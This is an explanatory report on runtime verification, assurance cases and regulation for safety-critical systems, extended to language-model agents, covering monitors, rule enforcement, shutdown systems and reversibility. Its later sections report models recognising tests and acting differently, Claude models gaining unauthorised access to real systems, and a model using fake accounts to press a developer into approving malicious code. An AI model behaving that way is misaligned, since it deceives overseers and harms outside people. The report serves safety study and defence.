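A proof about a drone's movement does not show that the monitor's software is free of bugs. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors. Engineers describe a monitor in Copilot, and a compiler translates the description into a program in C. The researchers' tool, CopilotVerifier, then proves that each C program behaves as described. Proving the compiler correct would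 cover every program at once, but similar projects have often taken several years, while the researchers built CopilotVerifier in just under one year.

The method, called bisimulation, shows that two programs' behavior matches at every step. One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 degrees and turns it off above 21. The Copilot description treats the temperatures as an endless sequence, while the C program stores only five and overwrites the oldest.

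CopilotVerifier first proves that the stored temperatures match the sequence at the start. It then proves that if they match before a step, they also match after it, and that both versions turn the heating on or off at the same times. Together, these results show that the two versions always behave the same way. The tool can also prove that the C program never crashes.

Running CopilotVerifier on Copilot's own test examples exposed several bugs in the compiler, including unsafe use of memory. In one case, a function that should have returned 0 for an input of 0 returned 1 in the C program. Copilot's developers have since fixed these bugs. NASA has also used the tool to verify monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The engineers relied on random tests for part of the evidence, for example to show that the monitors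 used a limited amount of time and memory.

Engineers still have to trust some parts without proof. CopilotVerifier analyses the C program with the compiler's optimisations turned off, but engineers may fly an optimised version. It proves that the C program performs the same decimal calculations in the same order as the engineer's description, but not that the results are accurate enough after rounding. It also cannot detect a wrong requirement. If an engineer typed 81 degrees instead of 18 in the thermostat's description, the tool would prove that the C program matched the description, including the mistake.

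### Assurance cases that change in operation

An assurance case written before deployment has to allow for unknown conditions. If it assumes the worst about all of them, the system may be safe but not very useful. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses conditional safety certificates to avoid this. Each certificate states what a system guarantees and what it requires from other systems and its surroundings. Certifiers can approve the certificate in advance, and the system checks during operation whether those requirements are met.

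Their example is a truck that automatically follows another truck closely to reduce air resistance and save fuel. The safe distance is

d = v_F·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_F + a·ρ)²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The follower can brake at a rate of at least b_F, and the leader at a rate of at most b_L.

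Suppose both trucks travel at 20 metres per second, a is 1 metre per second squared, b_F is 5 and b_L is 6. The safe distance is 11.5 metres if the trucks' wireless connection lets the follower react in 0.2 seconds, and 31.3 metres if a poor connection raises the reaction time to 1 second. A conditional certificate lets the follower stay 11.5 metres behind when the connection is good and drop back when it gets worse, instead of always staying 31.3 metres behind.

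The trucks may come from different manufacturers, so the follower also depends on the leader's guarantee. If the leader can actually brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 6, the follower needs 19.8 metres even with a good connection. The trucks can check that their certificates match, but someone has to verify the braking figures beforehand.

Other methods are for systems that change more extensively. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe ENTRUST, which combines design-time and run-time verification for systems that may reconfigure themselves. For example, if an underwater vehicle switches to a different set of sensors, evidence about the old set may no longer support its assurance case, so the case needs evidence about the new sensors before the vehicle relies on them.

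Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that would connect the claims in an assurance case to monitors, but they have built only the design-time part. If an assumption failed in operation, its monitor would reopen the claim that depends on that assumption. Another type of monitor would track how much confidence the evidence supports and reopen a claim if this fell below a threshold, such as 0.95.

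Reviewing a reopened claim may take days, so operators need a rule for what the system may safely do in the meantime. For the nuclear inspection robot, they might allow patrols to continue if the open claim concerns the battery's long-term wear, but not if it concerns the radiation sensor.

### What a software update changes

A safeguard should make the primary controller easier to update, because developers can leave the verified parts unchanged. The 2021 edition of F3269 allows upgrades to the primary controller after certification, with the aim of keeping changes to the approval small.

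In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (2020), Peterson, DeVore and colleagues use the example of an automatic landing function for an electric air taxi. They counted how many assurance activities were needed to certify it by conventional methods and how many with a safeguard.

| Assurance activities | Conventional methods | With a safeguard |
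|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and system level | 110 | 110 |
| Software | 880 | 848 |
| Total | 990 | 958 |

The first version would need only 3% fewer activities with a safeguard. The advantage is greater for later versions. In one scenario, an update needed as few as one-seventh as many activities, because developers did not have to verify the monitor again. But the study counted activities rather than hours of work. Peterson and colleagues expected defining the monitor's boundaries to take substantial effort, so the first version might take more work with a safeguard.

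An update to the controller may also make an unchanged safeguard less effective. If the new controller causes dangerous situations ten times as often, the rate of harm in the first calculation rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. An update could break an assumption behind the safeguard's proof, for example by letting the drone fly faster. The new controller might also start using the monitor's altitude sensor, so that one sensor fault could affect both. To rule out these problems, developers have to test the new controller and recheck the assumptions, but they do not have to repeat the whole proof.

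### What regulators require before and after approval

Regulators differ in who examines the evidence and in how much they expect to learn after a system enters service.

| Rules | Before approval | In service | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft (FAA and EASA) | The authority reviews the safety assessment, test results and development process | Manufacturers report failures, and the authority can order repairs | The authority approves major changes; some manufacturers may approve minor ones |
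| Road vehicles (United Nations rules) | An approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, and tests the vehicle | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety problems | The approval authority reviews updates that affect what it approved |
| Road vehicles (US federal rules) | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the standards | The regulator investigates defects and can order a recall | The manufacturer remains responsible |
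| Autonomous weapons (US Department of Defense) | Senior officials review the system before development and again before fielding | The armed service that owns the system monitors it | The changed system goes through verification and testing again |

Aviation has the most demanding requirements before approval. For large airliners, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, generally set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The safeguard in the first calculation would miss this target by a factor of about 1,100. Regulators set looser targets for many smaller aircraft because fewer people are at risk.

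Following F3269-21 does not by itself earn an aircraft approval. The manufacturer has to agree with the authority on which standards it may use to show that it complies with the regulations. When ASTM wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones that contained functions of this kind.

Aviation's usual software standards also fit neural networks poorly, because they expect engineers to trace each requirement to particular lines of code. SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have worked on this problem together since 2019. Their standard for machine learning in aircraft is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft that August. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft,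 with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until it is published, manufacturers have no finished joint standard to propose to the FAA or EASA for these systems.

The United Nations regulation on driverless cars, which is not yet in force, requires the manufacturer to show that it manages safety well as an organisation, present a safety case, pass tests and monitor its vehicles in service. The authority therefore has to judge the argument in the safety case, which is harder than checking a test result.

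Two voluntary standards can help manufacturers prepare that argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when low sun keeps a camera from detecting a pedestrian. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger such hazards and keep looking after the vehicle enters service. UL 4600 specifies what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in the case still hold. If one claim is that the car brakes hard for no reason at most once in 10,000 miles, the manufacturer should count how often this happens.

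The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) goes further by treating testing as continuous. The guidebook is advisory, but it explains the department's binding directive on autonomous weapons and recommends applying the same principles to other autonomous systems. Because complete testing before deployment is often impossible, it recommends monitoring systems after the armed forces accept them, testing them regularly in realistic conditions, and having specialist teams try to make them fail.

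The guidebook also recommends run-time assurance during development tests. It warns that the safeguard needs additional verification, and that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

The directive requires testers to identify any new operating states that an update creates and to test each one. If the update changes how the system moves between states, they may have to test the whole system again. Suppose an update lets a drone go straight from searching to landing, when it previously had to hover first. Both states existed before, but nobody has tested the direct switch between them, and the drone may have used the hover to check for people below.

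The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests, even if the software stays the same. A drone approved for flights over farmland might need a new assessment once people build houses there. Its monitors might not raise an alarm, because the drone could still be flying within every limit its designers set.

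## Do these methods carry over to software agents built on language models?

Run-time checks carry over well to actions that engineers can describe precisely, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Proofs and tests carry over less well, because nobody has equations for how an agent's actions affect the world, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. A software agent is usually easier to stop than a vehicle, but stopping it can leave a task half done.

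A software agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads a request and chooses a tool call, such as running code, sending an email or changing a database. A program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next call. This is a control loop like a car's, with tool calls in place of steering commands.

### Comparing an agent with a car

| Part | Car driving towards a wall | Agent that handles a company's purchases |
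|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Files, accounts, permissions, messages already sent, and everything the model has read |
| Disturbance | Wind and weak brakes, within known bounds | Text in emails and web pages, with no comparable bound |
| Safe set | All states in which the car can still stop in time | A formula for spending, but none for "do not mislead a supplier" |
| Backup | Full braking | Refuse the call, ask a person, or restore an earlier version |
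| Actions that cannot be undone | Hitting someone | Revealing a password, or deleting the only copy of a file |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines an agent's state as what the model constructs from its observations. That state may leave out the fact that determines whether an action is safe. For example, when an agent is about to delete a folder, its state may not include whether another copy exists. A car's distance estimate can also be wrong, but engineers can often bound that error in metres.

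Engineers can write down a safe set for some narrow requirements, such as a spending limit. Suppose an agent may spend €1,000, has already paid €400, and is about to sign a one-year contract that costs €60 a month and cannot be cancelled. A check of the amount spent so far would allow the contract because nothing is due at signing, but the monthly payments would take the agent €120 over its limit. The safe set therefore has to count what the agent owes as well as what it has paid. No such formula exists for deciding whether a message misleads a supplier, so a person or another language model has to judge each message, and either may be wrong.

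A software agent's backup is often simpler than a car's. A file does not move while the agent waits, so refusing a tool call is usually safe and leaves time to ask someone. Engineers can also try a command on a copy of a database first, which is more accurate than most simulations because the copy runs the same software. But a copy can't show how the recipient of an email will react, and waiting is not a safe backup for an agent that trades shares while prices are falling.

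### What release tests can show

If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action, the 3/n rule gives a rate of at most one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Testing a car's brakes does not change how well they grip, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and act differently.

The AI company Anthropic looked for signs that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised when it was being tested, and published the results in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal signals linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It also points out that the card gives little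 or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Suppose the model behaved well in 43% of the 3,000 tests only because it recognised them as tests. The other 1,710 tests would support a rate of at most one in 570, which is modestly weaker than the bound from all 3,000. However, the model may not recognise tests at random. A test that offers a chance to do serious harm probably looks more artificial than a routine task, so the model might recognise nearly all such tests. They would then provide almost no evidence about the most dangerous behaviour.

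A model that believes it is in a simulation may also be more reckless than usual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

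In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The testers had turned off the security safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases, so the results describe the model, the equivalent of a primary controller, without those safeguards.

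Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on recognizing the test may not.

Developers therefore combine tests with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised as a set of claims, much like an assurance case. One claim is that severe, hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is very unlikely. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, an examination of the training process, and alignment tests. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk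 from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but required no redactions.

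A safety argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so more capable models need stronger safeguards. METR had access to much more non-public data for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

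OpenAI has said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

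Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec lets engineers write rules for an agent and enforces them while the agent runs. Each rule has three main parts.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Names the event that activates the rule | The agent is about to transfer money |
| Check | Lists conditions that must all be true | The recipient is not a family member |
| Enforce | Specifies the response | Ask the user to approve the transfer |

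The response can also be to stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule was broken so it can plan again.

The researchers built AgentSpec into LangChain, a common toolkit for agents, by intercepting the function that runs each step of the loop. AgentSpec can apply rules before a tool call, after the call returns, and when the agent finishes. Applying rules before the call matters most for safety, because a proposed call has no effect until the program carries it out. As with a Simplex filter, the rule does not depend on how the model arrived at its proposal.

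In the first experiment, an agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The totals below are sums of the published results for each category.

| Outcome | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Agent was about to run code | 422 |
| A rule flagged the code | 333 |
| The researchers then judged the flagged code harmless | 58 |

Of the 89 programs that no rule flagged, 58 were in two categories where the agent had not included the flaw it was told to write. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the remaining missed programs had a side-channel weakness, which can leak information through, for example, how long a calculation takes.

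About 17% of the flagged programs were harmless, even though every instruction was meant to be risky. That share could be much higher in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are rare. The experiment included no ordinary programming tasks, so it did not measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

A second experiment, with an agent that controls a robot arm, did include safe tasks. Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in any one category. With rules, it completed none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule prevented 96 hazards by letting the agent pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet. In a third experiment, a driving system with AgentSpec's rules obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

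These results show that short rules can prevent many known hazards. They are weaker evidence that such rules can prevent unexpected ones, because the researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot arm, about 96% of the actions the rules blocked were dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Current models would probably write better rules, but they would still have to infer what the user wants from a vague request such as "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results".

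AgentSpec adds little delay. Loading a rule takes about 1.4 milliseconds, and checking its conditions takes 2.8 milliseconds for the programming agent and 1.1 for the robot arm. The programming agent takes 25.4 seconds per task on average, so 100 checks would add about 1%. Asking a person or another language model takes much longer.

Rules of this kind work best when a single call is clearly dangerous. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list, compress a file and upload a file to a public folder, but doing all three with the same data would publish the list. OpenAI has found that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. AgentSpec's conditions can depend on an agent's earlier actions, so engineers could write a rule against the read, compress and upload sequence, but only if they anticipated it.

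A language model that reads the agent's whole record may notice a sequence of actions that nobody anticipated. This takes much more computing power than checking rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* puts the computing power for the company's monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

Software agents also leave detailed records that developers can search later. After finding its fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Automatic checks for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth, so developers need to check both that a search covers the right records and that it recognises an incident.

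### Checking a proof of each step

A stricter approach is to require a proof before each action takes effect. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes this for groups of agents and other software, using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Each component has conditions that its state must always satisfy and a law that limits how the state may change. A proposed change remains tentative while each component involved votes on it. A coordinating component then checks the votes and any conditions that apply to the group. The change takes effect only if every check succeeds.

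Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of €1,000, and each proposes to spend €600. Either purchase is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the budget, so their coordinator rejects the combined proposal. Gopinath proved in Lean that if every component and coordinator meets its own obligations, the whole system meets its specification. A coordinator can be a component of a larger group, so the proof also covers systems with many levels.

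A system that refuses every request would never break a safety rule, so Gopinath also requires it to be capable of useful work:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_min is the set of behaviours the system must be able to produce, L_system is the set it can produce, and L_max is the set it is permitted to produce. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The step-by-step checks enforce the upper limit, L_max, but designers have to show separately that the system can produce every behaviour in L_min.

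The proposed network of communicating proof checkers does not yet exist. Gopinath states that building it would require proving that the software and its effects on the outside world match the model. For example, a proof might show that a €400 payment keeps the agents within budget, but a network fault could cause the bank to process it twice. A proof also covers only what the specification contains, and Gopinath leaves the choice of acceptable limits to people and institutions.

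Physical systems have this gap too. ModelPlex deals with it by comparing each measured result with the model's prediction. A program could similarly compare the agents' records with the bank's after every payment, which would detect a double payment before the agents spent more. There may be nothing comparable to measure for a requirement such as not misleading a supplier.

### Undoing an agent's actions

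Whether a check can wait until after an action depends on whether someone can still reverse the action.

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Restore the previous version | Decisions people made using the wrong version |
| Paying an invoice | Ask for a refund | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of its contents |
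| Publishing a password | Change the password | Anything someone copied while it worked |

A monitor that reviews an agent's record ten minutes after it acts may be enough to protect a file with saved versions, but it can't stop an email from being sent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that block an action. Designers can also make some actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or keeping deleted files for 30 days.

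### How quickly can an agent stop?

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room works. To stop a job, a monitor or a person sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. Those are all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs; the company's customer services have separate shutdown procedures.

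An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in 35 seconds, and 1,000 such agents could make 7,000. The time before the decision may matter more. In August, OpenAI set a rule that requires a pause if nobody has cleared an alert within 30 minutes, and an agent working at the same rate would make 360 calls in that time. Control Room can shorten this delay because, according to 凤凰网, the monitoring system can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough.

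Restricting what an agent can reach also reduces the danger when stopping it takes time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. This restriction is impractical for the many agents in ordinary use that need internet access to do their work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

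Blocking further model output prevents an agent from choosing new actions, but does not by itself stop a program the agent has already started. If the agent has launched a script that takes an hour to delete old files, someone has to stop the script as well.

### Leaving a half-finished task in order

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 600. The records may now be split between the old database and the new one. A database transaction prevents this by applying either all of a group of changes or none of them. If the agent stops early, the database discards the incomplete group.

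A transaction usually can't cover services that belong to different companies, so an agent that books a flight and then a hotel needs a way to cancel the flight if the hotel is full. If someone halts the agent between the two bookings, it can't cancel the flight itself. A separate program therefore has to record the completed steps and be able to reverse each one or finish the task.

Some tasks pass through a dangerous state on the way to a safe one. For example, an agent might turn off a firewall to install an update, and halting the agent then would leave the network exposed. Engineers can let the agent turn the firewall off only once a timer is running that will turn it back on after ten minutes. This is similar to Black-Box Simplex, which accepts a new command only with a stored plan for reaching a safe state. The timer has to run outside the agent so that halting the agent does not also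 stop the timer.
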